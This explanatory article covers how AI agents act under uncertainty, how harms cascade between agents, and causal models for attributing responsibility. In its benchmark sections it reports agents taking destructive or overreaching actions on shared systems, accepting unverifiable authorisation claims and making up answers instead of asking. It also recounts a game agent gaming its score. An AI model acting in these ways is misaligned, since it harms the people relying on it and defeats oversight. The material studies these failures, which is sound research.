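# AI agents making consequential decisions under uncertainty: why harm is hard to trace and how failures spread

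## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to say that it caused harm?

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal someone has given it, choosing its own steps as it repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and observes the result. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. While a chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can send an email, change a database record or place an order itself, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has checked them.

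When such a mistake hurts somebody, it is often hard to find out what happened. The person who set the goal did not choose the harmful step, and other organisations' software may already have reacted to it by the time anyone notices.

### The loop and its parts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes agents from other uses of a language model by the loop they run in. An agent plans how to make progress, acts on its environment with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and starts again. A program that sends one prompt to a model and files the answer has no loop, so by this definition it is not an agent. The loop lets an agent try a second approach when its first one fails. It also means that the agent's twelfth step depends on the result of the eleventh,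 which nobody could have predicted from the original instruction alone.

An AI agent consists of a model, the software around it, and a set of permissions. The model does the planning, taking in text and producing text. Software that Reid and colleagues call the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. More software, the scaffold, connects the model to particular tools and services, such as a web browser or a memory store. The organisation running the agent decides which actions it is permitted to take, and the harness may include checkpoints where an action waits for a person's approval. A fault can occur in any of these parts. The model may misjudge, a tool may return stale data, or the permissions may be far wider than the job needs. An investigator can start with the trace, which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results.

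When Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans", they mean only that it produces outputs we would associate with planning if a human had produced them. The same applies to "misread" and "decide" below.

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another. Agents that read and write the same files qualify, even if they never exchange messages.

### An invented example

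This case is invented, but each step in it is ordinary.

1. A hospital's pharmacy manager sets up an ordering agent. Its goal is to keep medicines in stock without waste, and it has permission to place and cancel orders with no further approval.
2. The agent looks up an antibiotic. The stock record contains the figure 40, meaning 40 vials. The agent takes it to mean 40 boxes of ten vials, ten times the real supply.
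3. A delivery of 300 vials is due. The agent cancels it as surplus.
4. The supplier's own agent registers the cancellation and reassigns the 300 vials to a depot in another region.
5. The stock figure for the local depot drops. Agents at other hospitals check that figure, treat the drop as the start of a shortage, and order more than their hospitals need. The depot sells out.
6. Four days later a pharmacist finds the shelf nearly empty and tries to reorder. Nothing is left, and a patient who needs the antibiotic goes without it.

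The misreading is the only clear error. The supplier's agent did what a sensible stock clerk might do with goods a customer had just refused, and each of the other hospitals could defend its larger order as caution. The agents affected one another through an order book and a number on a screen, and none of them sent another a message saying there was a shortage.

### Why the path from instruction to harm is hard to follow

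*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree instead of drawing a line between agents and other systems. It describes four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. The paper's argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it predates most of today's agents (its examples include AutoGPT, an early program that chained together calls to GPT-4). It is still useful because each characteristic has a specific effect on how an outcome can be traced back to what a person asked for.

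Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete directions. Chan and colleagues illustrate it with a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and takes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and its user no longer has to specify which papers matter, and may not be able to. The system now makes choices that a person would once have made and could later have explained. In the hospital, the manager never mentioned cancelling this delivery, so an investigator can learn almost nothing from her instruction about why it stopped.

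Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without human intervention. Greater directness shortens the path from the system to the harm, but it also leaves fewer people who can say what happened. A pharmacist who had to approve the cancellation might have noticed the confusion over units, and would at least have remembered approving it. Chan and colleagues regard directness of impact as the characteristic closest to what people usually call autonomy, and they argue that autonomy alone does not amount to agency. Many factory robots, for example, run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

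Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness as the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. A system can do well on such an objective without serving the purpose behind it. They cite a system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which left the course and turned in circles indefinitely, scoring highly but never finishing the race. This kind of failure is easy to miss because the measure people are watching looks fine. If the hospital judged its ordering agent by how little medicine expired, the agent would have looked good even on the day it cancelled the delivery.

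Long-term planning is the degree to which a system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead, in pursuit of its goal. A choice on Monday becomes the reason for a choice on Thursday, which may look sensible when examined alone. Chan and colleagues warn that analysing a single decision is unlikely to explain an overall plan. They also point to delayed harms, in which no single action seems to matter but the total does lasting damage. Such harms are hard to trace because there is no single dramatic event to work back from. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that, on some evidence, may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States.

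The hospital's agent has a good deal of the first three characteristics but does hardly any long-term planning. It made its bad decision in one step, and everyone else's agents added the rest of the path. A short, simple task can therefore leave a long, complicated trail.

### Cause, prevention and responsibility

A causal chain is a series of events in which each helps cause the next. The simplest way to check whether an event belongs to the chain is the but-for test, which lawyers use. An event is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

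The cancellation passes the test because without it the 300 vials would have arrived and the patient would have received the antibiotic. The misreading also passes, since it led to the cancellation. The supplier's transfer of the stock passes too, because without it the local figure would not have dropped, the rush would not have started, and the vials would probably still have been there when the pharmacist reordered. The manager's decision to let the agent cancel orders without approval passes as well.

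The but-for test counts many things as causes and does not rank them. It also depends on a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The last paragraph said "probably" because nobody can observe what the other hospitals' agents would have done had the figure not changed. In some cases the test gives an answer that seems plainly wrong. If the other hospitals would have emptied the depot without any one hospital's excess order, no single order is a but-for cause, although together the orders emptied it.

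The hospital's chain is also a cascade, meaning that one failure caused further failures or made them more likely. Not every chain is a cascade. If the hospital had been the supplier's only customer, the error could still have harmed the patient without spreading to anyone else. Cascades among agents are hard to stop because, as Reid and colleagues warn, a failure can spread through such a system faster than a human can intervene.

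People often use "the agent caused it" to answer three different questions: what produced the harm, who could have prevented it, and who should be held accountable. At best, it partly answers one of them.

What produced the harm is a factual question about events, and Reid and colleagues call answering it attribution. They consider attribution a straightforward matter of record keeping when only one agent is involved. When several are involved, someone may have to reconstruct the chain of events afterwards, and some outcomes have no single point of failure.

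The people who could have prevented the harm are those who had enough control and information to do so, and they can include people who did nothing. Whoever built the stock system could have put the word "vials" beside the number, and the supplier could have held cancelled goods for a day before moving them, though neither made the error. Reid and colleagues ask who is in a position to act on each type of failure. They conclude that more and more of the available controls fall outside an organisation's reach as its agents deal with agents belonging to others.

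Who should answer for harm caused by an AI agent is a question of law and ethics that the facts about causes do not settle. Chan and colleagues write that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. Some critics regard AI agency as a myth that masks the human choices behind a system. Chan and colleagues share the worry about masking but draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that people who think AI systems cannot have agency will fail to notice when they are handing over their own. They draw a comparison with employment, where an employer does not control everything an employee does, yet a court can hold the employer liable for negligent hiring when the employee causes harm.

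That comparison shows persuasively that people can be fully responsible for something they only partly control, but it is less help in deciding which people are responsible. The candidates include the pharmacy manager, the firm that sold the agent, the developer of the model and the supplier. Chan and colleagues would add the economic incentives and company cultures that shaped what each of them did.

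### What people give agents to do in late 2026

In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and startups, and found two dominant patterns. Inside organisations, agents help staff with coding, research and scheduling, where a person can review the result or a program can check the code. Agents that deal with outsiders mostly have narrow tasks, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering customers' queries from a handbook. Few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across different parts of the business, though coding agents do start helper agents, and different employees' agents may interact through a shared calendar or document. Consumers face fewer restraints, because they can give open-ended requests to agents such as OpenClaw without a risk department's approval. By this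 account, the invented hospital, where an agent can cancel orders freely, is somewhat ahead of common practice.

The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has grown quickly. It is usually measured by the 50% time horizon, devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as how long humans take to complete the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the figure at about five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported from METR's latest update that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and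 that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

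Agents do less well at everyday work than on the benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those in Google's. Models are especially weak at judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations for its researchers, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

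These figures all measure difficulty, but an easy action can also cause harm, such as cancelling a delivery with a single command. The damage an agent can do depends more on its permissions and on who relies on the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents carrying out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The invented hospital, by contrast, gave its agent an easy job and the authority to stop a medicine from arriving.

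## How do agents decide when they do not know what their actions will do?

The hospital's ordering agent was wrong about the stock count when it cancelled the delivery, but it could have doubted other things too. An agent may be unsure of the state of the world, what its instructions mean, whether it is authorised to act, or what its action will lead to. These doubts have different remedies, so it helps to separate them before asking how much doubt should stop an agent from acting.

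### What an agent may be unsure of

The state of the world consists of facts that hold whatever the agent does next, such as the number of vials on the shelf. The agent cannot work out the unit of the figure 40 by reasoning more about it, so it has to look somewhere else. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) compares this to a Rubik's Cube behind a screen that shows one face at a time. It borrows the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's distinction between epistemic actions, which uncover information, and pragmatic actions, which directly advance the task. Opening a box to count the vials would be epistemic, and cancelling the delivery was pragmatic.

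Agents also rely on facts that used to be true. *STALE* (2026) tests whether they notice when something in their memory is no longer true. In a small check that ran the same cases five times, every model scored well below 60%. In the 2026 break-ins, the Claude models that misjudged whether their targets were real were also mistaken about the state of the world.

An agent that is unsure what its instructions mean needs a different remedy. The pharmacy manager told the agent to avoid waste, but she may not have wanted it to cancel medicine that the hospital would probably use within the year. Stock records don't show what she wanted, so the agent has to ask her.

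An agent can have permission in software to take an action that nobody has authorised. The hospital's software let the agent cancel any order, but that does not show that the manager had agreed to let it cancel this one. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked. Sometimes an agent's only evidence of authorisation is someone's claim. Anthropic found in testing that its model Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5.

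Finally, an agent can get all of this right and still not know what its action will lead to. The hospital's agent could not look up whether the supplier would reassign the 300 vials, because the supplier's agent had not yet acted. The hospital's agent could only estimate the reaction, or prefer an action that somebody could undo.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose cancelling the delivery saves the hospital 10 units of money, a wrong cancellation costs it 1,000, and a check that reveals the true count costs 1. Suppose also that the agent has a 5% chance of having the count wrong.

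If the agent cancels at once, it saves 10 but runs a 5% risk of losing 1,000, so the expected value is 10 − 50 = −40. If it spends 1 to check first, it cancels only if the count is right, which happens 95% of the time, so the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. Leaving the delivery alone without checking has an expected value of 0.

The check should be compared with 0, not −40, because a sensible agent that could not check would leave the delivery alone. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a rule for when an agent should ask its user a question. The value of a question is the expected value of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best decision without it. The agent asks only if that difference exceeds the cost of asking. Here the information is worth 9.5 and costs 1, so the agent should check.

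Let p be the chance that the count is wrong. Cancelling at once is worth 10 − 1,000p, and checking first is worth 10(1 − p) − 1, or 9 − 10p. Cancelling at once is therefore better than checking when p is below 1/990, or about 0.1%. When p is above 90%, the count is so likely to be wrong that the agent does better to keep the delivery without checking.

| Chance that the count is wrong | Cancel at once | Check first | Leave the delivery alone |
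|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 5% | −40 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 95% | −940 | −0.5 | 0 |

An agent that is 99% sure of the count should still check, because a 1% chance of error is ten times too high for these stakes.

The 5% was an assumption. If the pharmacy had audited thousands of stock readings, it would know roughly how often its agent misreads one. Nobody knows that rate for a newly installed agent. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases with known probabilities and "uncertainty" for the rest.

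An agent has less need to know the probability of a misreading when it has an easy, reliable way to check. Suppose that probability could be anywhere from 0.01% to 20%. Across that range, the value of cancelling at once falls from 9.9 to −190, while the value of checking first falls only from 9 to 7. Checking is worse by less than 1 at the low end and better by almost 200 at the high end, so the agent can choose to check without settling on a probability. It can't do the same when it is unsure how the supplier will react, because there is nothing to check.

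The sum also holds only if checking affects nobody else. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites a classic result that free information cannot hurt a single decision maker, who can always ignore it. But it can hurt when several parties interact. Traders, for instance, can be worse off if somebody announces an outcome before they trade. A hospital that asked its supplier whether it could replace 300 vials at short notice might start the rush it feared.

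### Costs that the agent's score leaves out

If the loss is L instead of 1,000, cancelling at once is the better choice only when p is below 1/(L − 10), so the threshold falls as the loss grows.

If the supplier held cancelled goods for a day, the hospital could reverse a mistake for, say, 20. The threshold for checking would rise from 0.1% to 10%, so at a 5% chance of error the agent would do slightly better to cancel without checking (9 against 8.5). Harm to outsiders would lower the threshold. If a wrong cancellation also caused 4,000 in harm to other hospitals and their patients, L would be 5,000 and the threshold would fall to about 0.02%. An agent that worked only from the first hospital's accounts would check too rarely, because those accounts would leave out the 4,000.

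If an agent is scored only on whether it completes its task, the loss L counts as zero. Cancelling then earns 10 whatever the true count, and checking can only lower the score. This can happen even if nothing in the agent is faulty. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the usual benchmarks, under which an agent that deletes the wrong branch of a code repository has still "done something".

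Their own benchmark records what the agent changed and whether it should have. It has 69 tasks in software operations, such as deleting old files or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident or on the known behaviour of a tool. They worded each task in 32 ways and gave every version to five combinations of model and harness, with approval prompts switched off. Some wordings placed the operation on a contained system, and others placed it on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

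The agents acted almost as often on far-reaching systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), although by the arithmetic above, the second set of wordings should have made them much more hesitant. When they acted, they touched the wrong object or did more than the task required in 56% to 68% of cases, depending on the combination (27% to 46% of all runs). Overreach was most common in tasks that went through infrastructure that many services share, such as traffic routing.

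Most of these models were small, and the higher stakes appeared only in the wording, so the result may not carry over to the strongest models. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. Anthropic wrote in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Both findings come from the companies' own tests, but they suggest the problem is shrinking and has not gone away.

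### Can agents tell when they are likely to fail?

The act-or-check rule needs a value for p, which Dong and colleagues get by asking the model. In their tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. But it depends on the model's estimate being accurate. In the hospital example, a model that put the chance of a misreading at 0.05%, when it was really 5%, would follow the rule and still cancel the delivery.

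Researchers test such estimates for calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. It discriminates well if it gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that gives every task a 70% chance and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all, so its confidence cannot help anyone choose which decisions to check.

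In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents running on three models from late 2025. A second agent on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the reviewers' average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the solutions were correct. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

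Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. For a one-line fix that failed, an ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would drop the new field and estimated 25%. Across all three models, the share of failed solutions that reviewers rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so the reviewers became less confident without getting better at telling the two apart.

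In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

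Rabanser and colleagues also show that errors in a benchmark can make agents look more overconfident than they are. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident. They therefore left out the 24 of 50 airline tasks in which earlier researchers had found errors. Such errors may explain some of the overconfidence in other studies, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as large as Gemini's 55 points.

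All of these ratings come at the end, when an agent that acts on the world may already have done the damage. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models for a confidence score at every step of long research tasks. They measured discrimination as the chance that a successful run had a higher score than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Discrimination averaged 0.85 at the last step, but halfway through, neither confidence nor any other signal they tried exceeded 0.60. This is partly because agents keep switching lines of search, so early confidence often concerns a plan that they later drop. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final score and restarting the run if it is low. That suits a research question, which an agent can attempt again without harming anyone, but restarting does not help if a supplier has already moved the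 vials.

None of these experiments comes close to testing the 0.1% threshold. A hundred tasks are too few to tell an error rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, and for the hospital, whether to check depends on that difference.

### Do agents ask when their instructions are incomplete?

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) presents 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps that an agent can complete only by talking to its user. For example, an agent asked to return "the shirt I bought last week" finds several shirts. In other tasks, the request is impossible, or the price has gone up and the agent needs approval. A language model played the user and gave only information a real user would have.

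The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the missing facts at the start, it completed 78.1%, so most of its failures came from the conversation rather than from using the apps. In failed runs, agents had asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions. Some didn't notice that information was missing, while others noticed and made up an answer.

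Agents differ in how often they ask users for clarification. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions on incomplete workplace tasks with a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. How often agents ask also depends on the harness. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, removing the goal, the background information or the rules, or making them vague. Over 20,160 runs, agents asked for clarification in 9% to 11% of incomplete cases in three harnesses and in 27% in the fourth.

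In *AM-Bench*, agents with full instructions completed 77.0% of tasks and broke a rule in about 1% of runs. When Huang and colleagues left the rules out, agents still completed 77.5% of tasks, but only 4.7% of runs complied with the missing rules. The low compliance is partly a result of the test's design, since an agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule it never saw. But the result is still worrying, because a manager who looked only at completed tasks would not have noticed the violations. Answering the questions that agents asked would have raised compliance to only an estimated 9.4%. When the goal was missing instead, answers would have raised completion from 13.8% to an estimated 38.0%.

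Ji and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why their agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but hardly more often when the stakes rose. An agent that sees three old branches can ask which one to delete. Higher stakes signal danger but do not point to a missing fact, so the agent has no obvious question to ask. Similarly, the hospital's agent had a number and a delivery date, and nothing it saw looked incomplete.

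Training can change how often agents ask questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. It is much less clear whether such training would also teach an agent to question a number that looks fine.

### Does an agent make the same decision twice?

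If a pharmacy's agent reads the stock count correctly in one test on the antibiotic order, that is weaker evidence that it can read stock counts than it would be for ordinary software. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, turning off deliberate randomness where the model allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 on a task, and one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for every model, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task.

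Huang and colleagues ran each case three times. On incomplete tasks, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in 36.1% of cases and in all three runs in 9.7%. A buyer who saw one good demonstration could easily overestimate how reliably the agent would perform in ordinary use.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined where repeated runs diverge. Agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87 out of 1) but varied more in the values they passed to those tools (0.69). Runs were correct 90.2% of the time under the conditions with steadier tool choice, compared with 61.2% under the least steady. Variation in the values had no significant link to correctness. That is reassuring for search queries, which an agent can word in many ways, but less so for order quantities, where 40 vials and 40 boxes would lead to different decisions.

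Consistency does not guarantee good judgment either. An agent that misread vials as boxes every time would score a perfect 1 for consistency, though its error would be easier to catch because a single test would expose it.

### What constant checking costs

Agents can also check too much. Checking has looked favourable so far partly because the invented check costs 1 and always works. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to choose one of 14 options and pay for each one it inspected. Before training, the agent found the best option early but still inspected all 14, at a total cost of 134, and finished with −40.71. After training, it stopped at eight inspections, chose the same option and finished with 66.29. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that agents weigh such costs poorly even in simple settings, and that giving them the relevant probabilities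 helps.

When people must approve an agent's actions, they tend to stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The company therefore paid for a study in which 1,053 testers worked through a coding session where one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

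Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, and the testers may have been careless because their own files were not at risk. But other evidence points the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

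Suppose such a reviewer must approve every cancellation in the hospital example. Each review subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of wrong cancellations and never blocks a right one. At a 5% chance of error, cancelling after approval is worth about −34. That is only slightly better than the −40 for cancelling without a check, and much worse than leaving the delivery alone.

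People seem to pay more attention when they are asked about something larger. Anthropic found that the same users who refuse 3% of an agent's individual permission requests reject 39% of its plans. A hospital could apply this by letting its agent reorder gloves without asking and having it consult the manager only about cancellations it cannot reverse, with the quantity and unit stated in the message.

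## Which of several contributing events caused the harm?

In the original hospital story, several events pass the but-for test, and an investigator has to choose among them. With a small change to the story, no event passes the test.

Suppose the hospital's agent cancels the order for 300 vials, as before. That same morning the supplier's agent, which has not yet received the cancellation, wrongly marks the batch as expired and drops the delivery. The warehouse ships an order only if neither agent has withdrawn it, so the vials would have stayed there even if only one agent had acted. Neither action is therefore a but-for cause. This is overdetermination, in which two or more events were each enough to produce the harm. Anyone who relied on the but-for test alone would have to conclude that neither agent caused the patient's loss.

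The but-for test also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause forestalls another. Suppose the supplier's agent is scheduled to remove expired batches at noon, but the hospital's cancellation takes the order off the list at nine, leaving nothing to remove. The cancellation fails the test because the noon job would have stopped the delivery anyway, yet hardly anyone would doubt that the cancellation stopped it. In the standard example, which Halpern (2015) retells in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first.

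Both puzzles are about actual causation, meaning what caused one particular outcome. Whether one kind of event tends to cause another is a separate question. Wrong expiry dates tend to stop deliveries, so the supplier should fix its batch records even if its noon job had no effect this time.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causation meant to handle such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in the 2015 paper. The definition applies to a model made of variables and equations. The overdetermined delivery needs three variables:

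- H is 1 if the hospital's agent cancels the order, and 0 if it does not.
- S is 1 if the supplier's agent drops the delivery, and 0 if it does not.
- L is 1 if the delivery is lost, and 0 if it arrives.

Background conditions, such as the bare figure 40 in the stock record, set H and S to 1. Halpern calls such conditions exogenous because their values are set outside the model. The delivery is lost if either agent cancels it, so L = H ∨ S, where ∨ means "or". The equation runs only from H and S to L, because losing a delivery does not make anyone cancel it.

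An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting H to 0 is like blocking the cancellation by hand. The agent has still misread the stock count, and the supplier's agent behaves as it did before. The analyst then recalculates L.

In the 2015 version, an event or a combination of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

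1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. If the event had been different, the outcome would not have happened, provided that the analyst may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the but-for test, except that the investigator may also hold other events fixed. Every but-for cause passes it, because the investigator can choose to hold nothing fixed. The third condition rules out naming "cancelling the order and filing the weekly report" as the cause.

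The cancellation and the loss both happened, but the cancellation alone fails the second condition. When the analyst sets H to 0, S is still 1, so L is still 1. Holding S at its actual value doesn't help, because that value is also 1. The supplier's mistake alone fails the second condition in the same way. Setting both H and S to 0 makes L equal 0, and neither action passes alone, so the pair meets all three conditions. The pair is therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each action "part of a cause".

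This distinction has a practical use. If the warehouse had held back an order only when both agents withdrew it, each action would have been a but-for cause, and correcting either agent would have saved the delivery. In the overdetermined case, saving it would have required correcting both. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each action counts as a cause in both situations, so the results don't show whether correcting one agent would have been enough.

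Preemption needs a more detailed model, because the equation L = H ∨ S doesn't show which agent's action took effect first. Let S now be 1 if the supplier's agent has marked the batch as expired. Add C, which is 1 if the cancellation removes the order, and N, which is 1 if the noon job removes it. C equals H. N is 1 only if S is 1 and C is 0, because the job cannot remove an order that is already gone. The delivery is lost if C or N is 1. On the day, H, S and C were 1 and N was 0.

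To test whether the cancellation was a cause, the analyst sets H to 0 and holds N at its actual value, 0. C is then also 0, so the order stays in place and the vials arrive. The cancellation is therefore a cause by itself. To test the supplier's mistake, she sets S to 0. C is still 1, so the delivery is lost whatever else she holds fixed. The mistake is therefore not a cause of this loss, which is what most people would expect.

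### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) proposes a score that distinguishes an agent whose action alone decided the outcome from one whose action was among many more than were needed. Judging only whether each action was a cause would not separate the two. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause would change the outcome. An event that is not a cause scores 0.

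In the overdetermined case, the cancellation becomes critical after one change: the supplier's agent no longer drops the delivery. The cancellation therefore scores 1/2, and so does the drop. Suppose instead that eleven agents decide by majority vote whether to cancel an order, and all eleven vote to cancel. Five would have to switch before any remaining vote to cancel became critical, so each vote scores 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5 to cancel, each of the six votes to cancel would have scored 1.

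The eleven agents' scores add up to 11/6 and the six agents' scores add up to 6, rather than 1, so a court could not use them directly as shares for dividing compensation. The scores also depend on which variables the causal model includes. If all eleven agents ran on the same language model and one flaw in it produced every vote, a variable for that flaw would score 1, because correcting it would change all the votes.

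Because the score uses the 2001 definition, it can also assign responsibility to an event that had no effect. Suppose one agent gives a second agent permission to cancel orders, the second never uses it, and a third cancels the order with its own permission. The 2001 definition lets the analyst imagine that the second agent cancelled the order and the third did not, in which case the permission would have been critical. That takes two changes, so the permission scores 1/3. Halpern discusses a case with the same structure, in which one person loads a gun that nobody fires, and the 2015 definition correctly does not count the loading as a cause.

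Responsibility in this sense assumes that everyone knows the facts. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible before acting, weighted by the probability of each. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live ammunition, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

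Under this measure, overconfidence lowers an agent's blame. An ordering agent that puts the chance of a misread count at 5%, and cancels the order knowing that a mistake would leave the hospital short, has a blame of 0.05 for the shortage. An agent that puts the same chance at 0.05% has a hundredth of that blame, although it has judged the risk less well. Chockler and Halpern's answer is to use the beliefs the decision maker should have had. They imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. His blame is 0 by his own beliefs, but high by the beliefs he would have held if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. They add that neither measure captures moral responsibility, since both ignore intentions and the other options a person had.

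### Worse off than what?

An action can cause a bad outcome without harming anyone. Suppose a hospital asks a depot's agent to lend it 20 spare vials. The agent refuses, as its rules allow, and a patient goes untreated. The refusal is a but-for cause of her going untreated. Whether it harmed her or only failed to help her depends on the baseline, the situation we compare hers with.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens and colleagues, 2022) takes a default action as the baseline. An action harms someone to the extent that she is worse off than she would have been under the default action, with every chance event turning out the same. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of wellbeing instead. An action harms someone under this definition if she ends up below that level and the action is an actual cause of her ending up there rather than somewhere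 better. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three authors, includes this contrast in its definition of a cause, so that one action rather than another causes one outcome rather than another.

| Account | Baseline | Did the refusal harm the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | The agent keeps its spare vials | No |
| Richens and colleagues | The agent lends them | Yes |
| Beckers and colleagues | A patient without treatment | No |
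| Beckers and colleagues | A patient with treatment | Yes |

The facts are the same in every row. The baseline has to come from outside the causal model, for example from a contract between the hospitals or the usual practice of lending medicine in a shortage.

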